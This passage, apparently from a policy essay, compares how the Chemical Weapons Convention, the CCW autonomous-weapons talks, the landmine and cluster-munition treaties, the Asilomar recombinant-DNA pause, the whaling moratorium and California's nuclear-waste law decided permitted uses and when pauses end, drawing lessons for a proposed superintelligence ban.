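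| Chemical | Peaceful uses | Schedule | Limit or threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mustard gas | Almost none | 1 | A state may hold at most 1 tonne of all Schedule 1 chemicals together |
| Thiodiglycol | Inks, dyeing | 2 | Declaration above 1 tonne a year, inspection above 10 |
| Phosgene | Plastics, pesticides | 3 | Declaration above 30 tonnes produced a year, inspection above 200 |
| Chlorine | Water treatment, plastics | None | None |

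Phosgene was among the deadliest gases of the First World War, but it has far higher thresholds than thiodiglycol because industry uses so much of it. Plants may legally exceed a threshold, but doing so opens them to inspection. Making a weapon is an offence even below the threshold. InDepthNews' *All Stakeholders Have a Role to Play* reported 4,232 industry inspections in more than 80 countries, and inspectors have carried out more since.

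Beyond these routine visits, any member that suspects a violation can demand an inspection anywhere on another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it, so a single holdout cannot block it. Governments have been very reluctant to use this power, and none did so in the Convention's first 25 years.

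An AI treaty could borrow the general purpose criterion fairly easily, since a general-purpose AI model has even more uses than thiodiglycol. Checking quantities would be harder. Once a company has turned thiodiglycol into ink, it can't use that thiodiglycol for mustard gas, and an inspector can weigh what remains. But the same AI model can translate a contract and later help to plan a cyberattack, and an inspector couldn't tell the two uses apart by measuring the amount of hardware or software.

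### Settling disputed uses by vote

The list of permitted purposes left room for disagreement, but governments also agreed on a way to decide. The annual conference of OPCW members first tries to reach consensus. If it can't, the chair postpones the decision for 24 hours, after which a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting can decide. Unlike the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, OPCW members use their right to vote, even on routine business. They passed a budget in 2021 by 102 votes to 12, with 18 abstentions, according to The Trench's *26th Session of the Conference of the States Parties (CSP-26)*.

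The same conference had to decide whether police may spray drugs that act on the brain. In October 2002, Russian special forces had used such an aerosol to end a hostage siege in a Moscow theatre. The Arms Control Association's *Arias Appointed for Second Term at OPCW* reports that it killed 125 people. Russia could say it had broken no rule, because law enforcement is a permitted purpose.

The OPCW's scientific advisers found that drugs such as fentanyl, which doctors can give safely under controlled conditions, have a very low safety margin as an aerosol. The spray spreads unevenly, people react differently, and the dose has to be high enough to work fast. *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (OPCW, 2021), a decision sponsored by 52 governments, declares the aerosolised use of these chemicals inconsistent with law enforcement as a permitted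 purpose. Members adopted it by 85 votes to 10, with 33 abstentions. China and Russia voted against it. Russia's envoy, Alexander Shulgin, told TASS that the decision ran counter to the Convention and did not specify which chemicals it covered, though farmers, drug companies and others use about 10,000 such substances.

Russia could have blocked the decision alone under a consensus rule, or if the sponsors had proposed an amendment to the Convention, which a single negative vote defeats. The sponsors instead presented their text as an understanding of what the Convention already meant, so they needed just two-thirds of the votes cast. The decision passed with the votes of only 44% of the membership, about the same share of states as had backed the UN's declaration on cloning. A government that rejects the sponsors' reading can still argue that its own obligations have not changed.

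Tear gas is the other unsettled case. Police may use it on a crowd, but soldiers may not use it as "a method of warfare", a phrase the Convention leaves undefined. Oddly, this lets governments use a weapon on their own citizens that they may not use on an enemy army. One reason for the military restriction is that troops under attack cannot tell at once whether a cloud is tear gas or a lethal gas, and may retaliate with a deadlier weapon. Another is that an army can use tear gas to drive people out of cover and then shoot them. The United States has long claimed exceptions for its forces, for example to rescue downed pilots or when an enemy hides behind civilians.

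Ukraine accuses Russia of using tear gas in this way, and says that since 2022 it has documented more than 14,000 cases of munitions filled with riot-control agents and other toxic chemicals. In November 2026 the OPCW announced that laboratories had found tear gas in samples from a trench that Ukraine says a Russian drone attacked. Thirty-four countries and the European Union then called on Russia to stop, according to a Reuters report in Dunya News, *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* (2026). Russia denies using illegal munitions and accuses Ukraine of using them. Russia has not claimed a right to use tear gas in the trenches, so the two governments publicly disagree about what happened rather than about the rule.

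### Stockpiles destroyed, and weapons nobody declared

Members have destroyed every chemical weapon they declared, over 72,000 tonnes in total. The United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023, according to OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2023). The original deadline was 2007, with extensions possible to 2012. Russia missed the later date by five years and the United States by eleven. Neither seems to have wanted to keep its weapons, but burning or neutralising nerve agent near people's homes was slow, expensive and unpopular. In Global Times' *China urges Japan to accelerate destruction of abandoned chemical weapons* (2026), Chinese delegates complain that Japan has missed its own deadlines for destroying the shells its army left behind in China.

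Syria's case shows that a state's declared stockpile can leave out chemicals it later uses as weapons. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. The OPCW verified the destruction of its declared stockpile by the following year. *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) recounts that Bashar al-Assad continued to use chemical weapons anyway. His forces dropped chlorine, which is not on the convention's schedules and which every country needs for its water supply, and used sarin that Syria was supposed to have given up.

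The other members could not force Assad to stop. Russia used its veto in the UN Security Council to end an earlier investigation into who was responsible, so in 2018 OPCW members voted by 82 to 24 to let the organisation name the culprits. In 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. The truth about Syria's stocks came out only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024 and the new government let inspectors look. In July 2026 members restored Syria's voting rights, citing a "significant change in circumstances" (Euronews, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights*, 2026). In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs from Assad's undeclared programme (Asharq Al-Awsat, *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons*, 2026).

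Inspections also cost money, and governments can weaken them by not paying, without having to oppose the Convention. By November 2026 members owed about €20 million in dues for the year, nearly a quarter of the OPCW's budget. RIA Novosti's *ОЗХО заморозит часть работы с 1 декабря из-за долгов по взносам* (2026) reports that the director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, had ordered staff to suspend operational activities from 1 December while she reviewed plans for 2027. Koblentz writes that the United States had also halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

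### Did a moral taboo produce the treaty?

In *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), Price says he believes the moral prohibition on gas is real and powerful. But in his account, its origins are more complicated than people coming to find gas abhorrent and governments then banning it.

After the First World War many people did not regard gas as especially cruel. The American Legion, a veterans' organisation, declared in 1926 that it was one of the most humane weapons of warfare. The chemical industry and its allies in the US and British armies exaggerated the danger of future gas attacks, hoping to win tariffs and save the chemical warfare departments from closure. Price and Tannenwald show in *Norms and Deterrence* that this instead frightened people into demanding a ban. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22 a subcommittee of experts unanimously advised treating gas like any other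 weapon, but the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, pushed through a total ban on first use. Delegates accepted it because it seemed only to restate the bans of 1899 and 1919, and because they could still prepare for gas warfare. The Washington treaty never took effect, but its clause on gas became the basis of the Geneva Protocol.

On this account, governments agreed on a rule while people still disagreed about the morality behind it, and the rule later helped bring about moral agreement. This is a problem for the view that ethical consensus must come first. The change shows in how those accused of using gas responded. In 1915 Germany defended gas as no crueller than artillery. When Iraq finally admitted using gas in the 1980s, it said that it supported the general prohibition and was defending its territory. In Syria both sides denied using gas at all. Price (2013), in *Taboo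 or Not Taboo*, took these denials as evidence that the attack had reinforced the taboo.

Others think morality had little to do with it. In ACOUP's *Why Don’t We Use Chemical Weapons Anymore?* (2020), the historian Bret Devereaux argues that the strongest armies gave up gas because it doesn't work for them. A mask costs about $270 and makes an enemy's gas nearly useless, while nothing a soldier can wear stops a one-ton bomb. In 1995, five members of a Japanese cult released about five litres of sarin in the crowded Tokyo subway, close to ideal conditions for a gas attack, and killed 12 people. Modern armies also win by moving fast, and gas contaminates ground they then have to cross. Gas is still useful to weak armies stuck in static fighting and for terrorising civilians, and people have kept using it in those cases. John Mueller, writing for the Cato Institute, adds that in the First World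 War conventional wounds were 10 to 12 times more likely to be fatal than gas injuries, and that most armies were quite happy to give up gas.

Price and Tannenwald reply that soldiers never agreed gas was useless. In the Second World War an American general called it the most promising weapon against Japanese troops in caves. The United States did not use it, although by their account Japan posed no threat of retaliation in kind. The French did not use gas in Algeria, and the Americans did not use it in Korea. Price and Tannenwald also argue that armies were unprepared for gas warfare partly because legal and moral opposition had kept gas from becoming a standard weapon. If so, the taboo partly explains why gas had little military value. A War on the Rocks essay that is not a defense of the taboo also concludes that chemical and biological agents are effective in counterinsurgency, as Rhodesia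 and Syria found.

Neither theory explains the timing. Governments had condemned gas in 1899, 1922 and 1925, and armies had known its limits since 1918, yet states kept their stockpiles until the 1990s. Shortly before the treaty, the Cold War ended, the Soviet Union accepted inspectors, and Iraq showed that gas was spreading.

Price and Tannenwald think the taboo against using nuclear weapons is probably stronger and more widespread than the one against gas, but the nuclear powers keep their arsenals because they believe they need them. Moral revulsion seems to have kept gas in a category of its own and made states more reluctant to use it, but states agreed to destroy their stocks when they no longer valued them much and could check that others were doing the same. If that is right, ethical agreement about AI would not be enough to make governments give up a system they considered decisive.

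The taboo has critics. Price himself notes that the deaths of more than 100,000 Syrians by other means had not moved foreign governments the way the gas attack did, though he thinks people should be grateful for the limits they manage to keep. A later book, *Syria and the chemical weapons taboo*, argues that applying the taboo to Syria made the crisis worse.

### What chemists did in the meantime

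In 1899, nobody proposed that chemists stop work until states had agreed on how their discoveries could be used. Such a rule would have prevented both benefits and harms, as the work of the German chemist Fritz Haber shows. In 1909 he found a practical way to make ammonia from the nitrogen in air, and fertiliser made by his process now helps feed roughly half of humanity. Six years later he supervised the release of chlorine at Ypres. The Nazis murdered about a million people with Zyklon B, a commercial pesticide, and a German chemist looking for better insecticides discovered the first nerve agent in 1936.

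If industrial chemistry had required prior agreement on its uses, it could not have begun until the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, or even later if the agreement had to cover tear gas. The Convention was also easier to negotiate because the industry already existed. By the 1980s governments knew which chemicals armies had turned into weapons and how much phosgene the plastics industry needed, so they could draw on experience when writing the schedules of controlled chemicals.

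States learned this through a great many deaths, and most supporters of a ban on superintelligence would say that humanity cannot learn about superintelligence in the same way. The worst gas attacks killed thousands of people, but the survivors could still negotiate afterwards.

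## The consensus rule in the talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have also tried to agree on acceptable uses of AI itself, and they have spent longest on weapons. An autonomous weapon finds and attacks targets by itself once somebody has switched it on. Diplomats in Geneva took up the subject in 2013, and in November 2026 they decided to keep working on it until 2028. A ban would require states to agree, and until they do, armies may develop and use these weapons under the ordinary laws of war.

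### How the Convention works

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which states adopted in 1980 to restrict weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike soldiers and civilians alike. Løvold (2026) explains in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that the Convention is a framework, with most of its rules in five protocols that each cover one category of weapon. The Convention's 128 members include the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel. By long practice they decide by diplomatic consensus, so any member can block a decision.

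A state that joins the CCW must accept at least two of its protocols but can choose which. Russia could therefore let other states adopt a protocol on autonomous weapons and never join it. It has still worked hard to prevent one, presumably because it expects such rules to put pressure even on countries that reject them.

Members of this forum have sometimes agreed on a ban by consensus. In 1995 they prohibited laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, before any army had put them into wide use. Armies gave up little, because they could keep the lasers they used for measuring distances and guiding bombs. The most recent protocol, on munitions left unexploded after a war, dates from 2003.

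### Thirteen years of talks

The members first held informal meetings of experts in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. A formal Group of Governmental Experts followed in 2017.

In 2019 the members endorsed eleven guiding principles, including that the laws of war apply fully to autonomous weapons, that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, and that policy should not hamper peaceful uses of the technology. In Sunstein's terms, these are abstract agreements. A commander who approves every shot is clearly responsible for what his drones hit, but one who sends out a hundred drones to hunt tanks for a day could also claim to be responsible, and the principles don't settle whether he may do that.

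Many members wanted to start negotiating a treaty at the review conference of December 2021, but the conference did not agree on a mandate. In 2023 the members gave the experts the more cautious task of working to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (quoted in Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). The experts could therefore draft parts of an agreement without first deciding what kind of instrument it would be or whether it would bind anyone.

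The Dutch chair compiled a draft that the group kept revising. It defined an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. The group worked under the rule, printed at the top of GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". So a government could accept the definition one year and reopen it the next if it disliked the rules attached to the definition.

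Even so, the number of states that said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft grew from 42 in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted 66 CCW members among them, just over half of the convention's membership. The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after the United States and Russia had weakened it considerably.

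Supporters of a treaty also went to the UN General Assembly, where a majority can pass a resolution.

| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | Opponents included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | Russia, India |
| 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Russia, North Korea |
| 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Russia, United States, Israel |
| 2026 (committee vote) | 163 | 5 | 9 | Russia, United States, Israel |

The United States voted for the 2023 resolution, which mainly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. By October 2026 the Assembly's disarmament committee had voted to call on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

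These totals overstate the support for a treaty, because an "instrument" can be a set of voluntary guidelines and the resolution itself is not binding. Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey did not vote against the resolution, yet all four resisted binding rules in Geneva a few weeks later, according to EU diplomats cited in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### The Review Conference of November 2026

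The conference opened on Monday 16 November with two timetables to consider. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, with a draft protocol by the end of them. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador chairing the relevant committee, had suggested 15 days in each of the next two years, with a draft protocol by 2028.

Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, in a dispute over whether observers such as the European Union could speak. Delegates met informally to get around the veto, but the observers had to stay out. The United States proposed five more years of talks, on optional guidelines.

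By the middle of the week, Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 supporting states, according to its *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Two-thirds of the CCW's membership is 86 states. If all 98 were members, they could have carried the decision under a two-thirds voting rule like that of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

Under the CCW's rule they had to win over everybody. The most detailed account of how they tried is Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), which comes from Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. The wording changed as follows:

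| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, but with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would specify and codify existing law, with further rules "where appropriate" |
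| Friday night | Negotiate a protocol; later, an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, presumed to be a protocol; finally, an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

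Negotiators agreed that a group of government experts will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on autonomous weapons and report in 2028. The mandate does not require the instrument to be legally binding.

The supporters of a treaty made nearly all the concessions. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that they were afraid of leaving with nothing, whereas Russia could do so and keep the freedom it already had. The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. Other delegates suspected that this was a bargaining tactic but had no way to check, and the claim was effective whether or not it was true.

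Other states besides Russia resisted binding rules, but they could leave the late-night objections to Russia. The United States wanted guidelines, France asked for a "hybrid document", partly binding and partly not, and Germany asked for an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol. If Russia had dropped its objections at two in the morning, another government might well have objected instead.

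How much the majority gained is disputed. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided, called the mandate "a significant step forward" in a statement (reproduced in Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, also praised it, but told the Associated Press that one could see the glass as half full or half empty. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which had asked for binding rules within a year, regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Beatrice Fihn, founder of Lex International, said that states were "pushing the can down the road for two more years" (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

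The new mandate goes slightly further than the old one. Since 2023 the experts had been drafting elements of an instrument, and they may now draft the instrument itself. The alternative wording proposed on Thursday, "consider and formulate", would have repeated the earlier task word for word. But the experts must agree on the text by consensus, and the members would then need a second consensus to adopt it as a binding protocol, so any state can veto it at either stage.

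### The objecting governments' reasons

Russia has argued for years that the existing laws of war, which forbid attacks on civilians with any weapon, are sufficient. In 2017 Russian diplomats also called the lack of working examples the main problem with the discussion, since nobody could sensibly regulate weapons that did not exist. That objection was reasonable then, but the war in Ukraine has made it largely obsolete.

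In a paper for the 2018 talks, the United States argued that autonomy can protect civilians because software can make a strike more accurate. For example, a missile that recognises the tank it is meant to hit may avoid hitting the bus next to it. This is a good objection to banning every autonomous weapon, which few supporters of a treaty want to do. Since 2021 the Red Cross has proposed banning two kinds, those whose effects nobody can adequately predict and those designed to attack people. It would put limits on the rest, so the missile in the American example could remain legal.

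Military advantage is probably the larger reason. A drone that depends on an operator fails when the enemy jams its radio link, so both sides in Ukraine have an incentive to let software finish the attack. The Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026, a month before the conference. A government that gave up such weapons would also struggle to check that its rivals had done the same. The difference between a drone that waits for a human's approval and one that doesn't can be a few lines of code, which an inspector cannot count the way they would count gas shells.

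While the talks have continued, campaigners say, autonomous weapons have already been tested or used in Ukraine and Gaza, though the Associated Press reports that they have been used in combat only a few times so far. The Pope and many humanitarian groups wanted rules in place before these weapons became too common to regulate easily. If they are right that regulation gets harder as the weapons spread, delay favours the objecting governments even if the talks eventually succeed, because a rule agreed in 2030 would require armies to give up weapons they had come to rely on.

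### The treaties on landmines and cluster munitions

Løvold concludes that states serious about binding rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW. Some of the same governments have done this twice before.

Antipersonnel mines explode when someone steps on them, often years after the fighting has ended. In 1996 the CCW's members agreed to restrict them but could not agree on a ban. That October the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited every country that wanted a ban to return to Ottawa within 14 months to sign a treaty banning them. The countries negotiated the treaty in Oslo under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States took part and asked for an exception for the Korean peninsula, among other changes. The others refused, and the United States did not join. In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty.

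Cluster munitions scatter small bombs over a wide area, and many do not explode until a farmer or a child finds them. When the member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) failed in 2006 to agree on a mandate to negotiate a ban, Norway started separate talks. In Dublin in May 2008, 107 states adopted a treaty, without the United States, Russia or China.

Three years later the CCW's members considered a weaker protocol, supported by the United States, that would have banned only cluster munitions made before 1980. About 50 states, most of them committed to the stricter treaty, objected that it would legally approve newer ones. This time the supporters of a full ban prevented consensus. Going outside the CCW had given them an alternative, so they no longer had to accept whatever the military powers offered.

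The landmine treaty has achieved a lot. Its members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and Mozambique, once one of the most heavily mined countries, finished clearing its known minefields in 2015. Recorded casualties from mines and other explosive remnants fell from about 9,000 in 1999 to about 3,500 in 2013, although new wars later pushed them back above 6,000. In 2023, members of the cluster munition treaty destroyed the last of their declared stocks. Some countries that haven't joined the treaties have changed their behaviour too. More than 50 countries once produced antipersonnel mines and only about a dozen still do, and the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions stopped making them in 2016.

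But neither treaty restrained the main military powers when they went to war or armed an ally. Russia has used both cluster munitions and antipersonnel mines on a large scale in Ukraine. The United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and antipersonnel mines in 2024, though Ukraine belonged to the landmine treaty.

Countries that feel threatened by Russia then began to leave. Lithuania left the cluster munition treaty in March 2025, the first country to do so. Between December 2025 and February 2026, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the landmine treaty. All five border Russia, which had never joined, so the treaty had denied them a weapon their most likely enemy was free to use. A member already at war cannot complete a withdrawal until the fighting ends, so Ukraine announced in 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, a step the text does not provide for.

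The departures weaken the treaties but do not undo them. About 160 countries still belong to the landmine treaty, and most do not border Russia. Under a consensus rule, the United States could have blocked the text in Oslo, so it might have won its exceptions and joined. But Russia and China would also have had to agree, and they had just shown in the CCW how little they would accept.

A treaty on autonomous weapons negotiated outside the consensus talks would probably turn out much like the landmine treaty. It could set a standard and stop many smaller armies from buying such weapons, while the countries that make the most advanced ones carried on. The General Assembly decides by vote, so its members could call a conference to write such a treaty without Russia's consent. However, armies would give up more by joining it than they did with the landmine treaty, because many could do without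 mines, while those now fighting with drones are unlikely to think they can do without autonomy.

### FLI's complaint about consensus

Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) blamed "the consensus principle of the CCW" for "an empty agreement" that would drag out discussions for years. It seems odd for FLI to condemn consensus here but require it for lifting a ban on superintelligence.

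The two positions are consistent if the aim is caution, because under a consensus rule holdouts would keep superintelligence banned but autonomous weapons legal. A cautious person should want it to be hard to agree to permit a technology and easy to agree to restrict it. Medicines regulators similarly demand years of evidence before they approve a drug but may suspend it on early signs of harm.

The thresholds also differ. FLI asked for *broad* consensus among scientists, and its statement gives no single dissenter a veto. By a comparable standard, 98 of 128 countries might well count as broad agreement to restrict autonomous weapons. There is public support as well. In a survey FLI ran with the polling company Dynata, 94% of British respondents favoured an international treaty to control the use of AI weapons. FLI is a campaigning organisation, and the question did not ask people to choose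 between a treaty and a military advantage, but even half that support would be more than most arms treaties have.

With this defence, FLI cannot rely on consensus being the fair way to decide, because it would support outvoting Russia. It has to argue that wrongly building superintelligence is far worse than wrongly delaying it. An American official who believes that autonomous weapons save civilians can use the same kind of argument to say that they should be allowed by default, and the two sides would then have to argue about the evidence.

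The outcome in Geneva also suggests that FLI's own proposal would be hard to carry out, since it needs states to agree on a ban first. Supporters could leave the consensus forums, as supporters of the landmine ban did, but they would gain much less. Mines buried in Mozambique injure people in Mozambique, so clearing them made the country safer whatever the United States decided. Joining a ban on superintelligence would not protect Mozambique in the same way if the United States and China refused to sign.

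## Pauses with checkable conditions: recombinant DNA, whaling, nuclear power and nuclear tests

Tying a halt to a measurable trigger, rather than to anyone's approval, seems to be a way to get around holdouts. Such a trigger is a condition people can check against a stated test, number or event, whatever their moral views. For example, a government that dislikes whaling would find it harder to deny a whale count than to withhold its consent for ever.

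Pauses with checkable conditions have a mixed record. In 1974 biologists paused some genetic experiments until they could contain the risk, and within eight months they had agreed on how to resume. Whalers, Californian power companies and campaigners against nuclear tests have waited 30 years or more for conditions that looked about as concrete to be met.

### Recombinant DNA

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. In 1973 researchers in California showed that they could splice a foreign gene into a small ring of DNA, put the ring into a bacterium and let the bacterium copy it. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had already shelved a plan to put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*. The virus causes tumours in rodents, and *E. coli* lives in the human gut.

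In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, and the other would give them DNA from animal viruses. The pause was to last until scientists had either evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to keep the modified organisms from spreading. The second option made the condition much easier to meet, because researchers who could contain a bacterium did not need to know exactly how dangerous it was.

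No law backed the letter, and the people who had paused their work also judged when to resume it. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues recount in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* that the letter's signatories had urged an international meeting, which took place on 24–27 February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in Pacific Grove, California. About 150 people came, most of them biologists.

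The participants agreed to match the containment to the risk. Physical containment ranged from ordinary good laboratory practice to sealed laboratories with airlocks. Biological containment meant using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Joining DNA from bacteria that already swap genes in nature needed very little of either. Putting DNA from an animal virus into bacteria needed a fairly secure laboratory and a weakened host, and experiments with the most dangerous germs remained prohibited. The participants voted on the organisers' draft, and nearly all of them accepted the principle. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, by then wanted to end the pause without new rules, but because the group decided by vote, he couldn't hold up the others.

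The weakened bacteria did not yet exist in the form the rules required. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, spent much of the next year altering *E. coli* until it could not build its cell wall without a nutrient scarce in the gut. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned the Asilomar scheme into guidelines with four levels of physical containment, and later that year it certified Curtiss's strain. The guidelines bound only researchers who took the agency's funding, and the penalty for breaking them was losing that funding. The agency began relaxing the rules in the late 1970s, as evidence accumulated that the hazards were smaller than people had feared. By 1982 regulators had approved insulin made by bacteria.

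Some of this was luck. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* says there had "as yet been no practical application" of the techniques, so hardly anyone was losing money during the pause. The participants were also a small group who read the same journals and depended on the same few funders.

The participants reached agreement partly by leaving out most of what people now call the ethics of genetic engineering. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, asked them at the start to set aside the alteration of human genes and the use of the technique in biological weapons. Participants also said little about who would own the results. Forty years later Baltimore chaired the summits on gene editing, which were devoted to altering human genes.

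Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the pause. Later critics, including the scholars of science Sheila Jasanoff and Benjamin Hurlbut, argue that Asilomar taught researchers to treat a public question as a technical one and to involve the public afterwards. Kennedy was right about who decided. Russo, in *Reconsidering Asilomar*, describes the participants as "an elite group". The outcome doesn't refute his complaint, because nobody knew in 1975 that the hazards would prove small, and people eager to resume work are poor judges of whether it is safe.

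But if the meeting had needed to settle the ethics of altering human genes before anyone could splice a gene into a bacterium, the experiments might still be on hold. Wider participation need not have caused such a delay. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked Harvard and MIT to put off the riskier experiments for three months, and later extended the request. A panel of residents heard evidence from both sides and in January 1977 recommended letting the work go ahead with a few precautions beyond the federal ones. The council agreed the next month. The residents only had to decide whether these experiments were safe enough to do in their city, and they did so in about half a year.

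### Commercial whaling

Whalers killed nearly three million whales in the twentieth century. The International Whaling Commission (IWC), a body of governments, sets the catch limits. In 1982 it voted by 25 to 7, with 5 abstentions, to set all commercial limits at zero from the 1985/86 season. The members promised to keep the decision under review on the best scientific advice, and to assess its effect on whale stocks and consider other limits by 1990 at the latest.

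The International Whaling Commission's *The 'moratorium'* gives two reasons for the vote. Members could not agree on catch limits because the data were too uncertain, and they had "differing attitudes to the acceptability of whaling". Better science could remove only the uncertainty. But the moratorium's wording implied that better knowledge might allow limits above zero for some stocks, so whaling countries could reasonably expect that good enough science would allow whaling to resume.

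The Commission's scientists designed a formula, the Revised Management Procedure, that needs only survey estimates of whale numbers, with their margins of error, and records of past catches. It sets lower catch limits when the estimates are less certain, and a limit of zero if a stock is below 54% of its estimated original size. The scientists tested the formula on simulated whale populations over a hundred years of hunting, including runs in which the surveys were badly wrong, and kept adjusting it until the simulated populations survived.

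The scientific committee unanimously recommended the formula. In 1993 the governments in the International Whaling Commission declined to adopt it, and the committee's chair, Philip Hammond, resigned in protest. The next year the Commission accepted and endorsed the formula, according to its press release. But in *Resolution 1994-5* (1994), the members confirmed that nothing in the resolution authorised any activity contrary to the moratorium. They also ruled out using the formula until they had added a wider scheme to the rules, covering matters such as inspectors and checks on catches. They negotiated over that scheme for another 12 years and never finished it.

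Even a finished scheme would not by itself have allowed commercial whaling to resume. Changing a catch limit requires a three-quarters majority of the members voting, according to a 2026 document of the Council of the European Union. In 2006 the whaling countries and their allies won a resolution calling the moratorium "no longer necessary" by 33 votes to 32. Green Left's *Whaling moratorium threatened* reports that this was their first victory in 20 years and that the resolution was not binding. Lifting the moratorium would have required 49 of the 65 votes cast.

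Their position has weakened since. In 2024 members backed the moratorium by 37 votes to 12 (Environmental Investigation Agency, *IWC affirms ongoing support for the global moratorium on commercial whaling*). In autumn 2026 Antigua and Barbuda and several co-sponsors proposed a resolution to make commercial whaling possible again. It was dropped on the last day of the meeting (Kessler, 2026, *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*).

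The three-quarters rule has also blocked the other camp. Since the 1990s, conservation-minded governments have tried to create a whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic. They narrowly failed in 2024, and taz's *„Bittere Bilanz“ für Meeressäuger* (2026) reports that they fell short again in 2026. The rule favours the status quo, which since 1986 has been a ban.

Morishita (2013), in *The Truth about the Commercial Whaling Moratorium*, puts the Japanese case that the moratorium is full of contradictions and that whales are not endangered. Minke whales, the main target of today's hunters, are not endangered, but North Atlantic right whales are, with only a few hundred left. He fairly complains that the condition changed, because governments that had justified the ban by scientific uncertainty kept it after scientists had found a way to deal with that uncertainty. In their defence, the 1982 text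 committed members only to "consider" other limits, and some of them, such as Australia, openly oppose killing whales for profit however many there are. Those members had supported a measurable condition, but meeting it would not remove their objection. The signatories of the superintelligence statement could likewise split over whether meeting its conditions is enough.

The countries that most wanted to hunt whales found ways around the moratorium. A member of the Commission that objects to a new limit by the deadline is not bound by it, and Norway used this right to resume commercial whaling in 1993. Iceland left the Commission and rejoined with a reservation to the moratorium. Japan withdrew its objection under American pressure, killed whales for decades under a research exemption, then left the Commission in 2019 and began hunting commercially in its own waters. Even so, the three countries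 together now catch around a thousand whales a year, compared with tens of thousands caught worldwide in the early 1970s. People who wanted whaling to stop can consider the moratorium a success, but it has failed as a temporary measure because it is still in force.

### Nuclear power in California

In June 1976 Californians voted about two to one against Proposition 15, which would have severely restricted nuclear power. Days before the vote, the state legislature had passed a milder set of laws, one of which still bars new nuclear plants.

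Section 25524.2 of the California Public Resources Code forbids the state's Energy Commission to certify a new fission plant until it finds that a method of permanently disposing of high-level waste has been demonstrated and that the responsible federal agency has approved it. High-level waste is mostly spent fuel, which stays dangerous for hundreds of thousands of years. The law does not require a disposal site to be open. A companion section sets a similar condition for reprocessing spent fuel.

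The drafters set out in detail how the ban would end. The commission would report its finding to the legislature and wait 100 legislative days. Either house could reject the finding by a majority of its members, but it would have to give reasons and, as far as possible, explain how to correct it. If the commission reviewed the matter and reached the same conclusion, only a statute passed by both houses could stop the finding from taking effect. The ban would therefore end if legislators did nothing, unlike the whaling ban, which stays in place unless the whaling commission acts.

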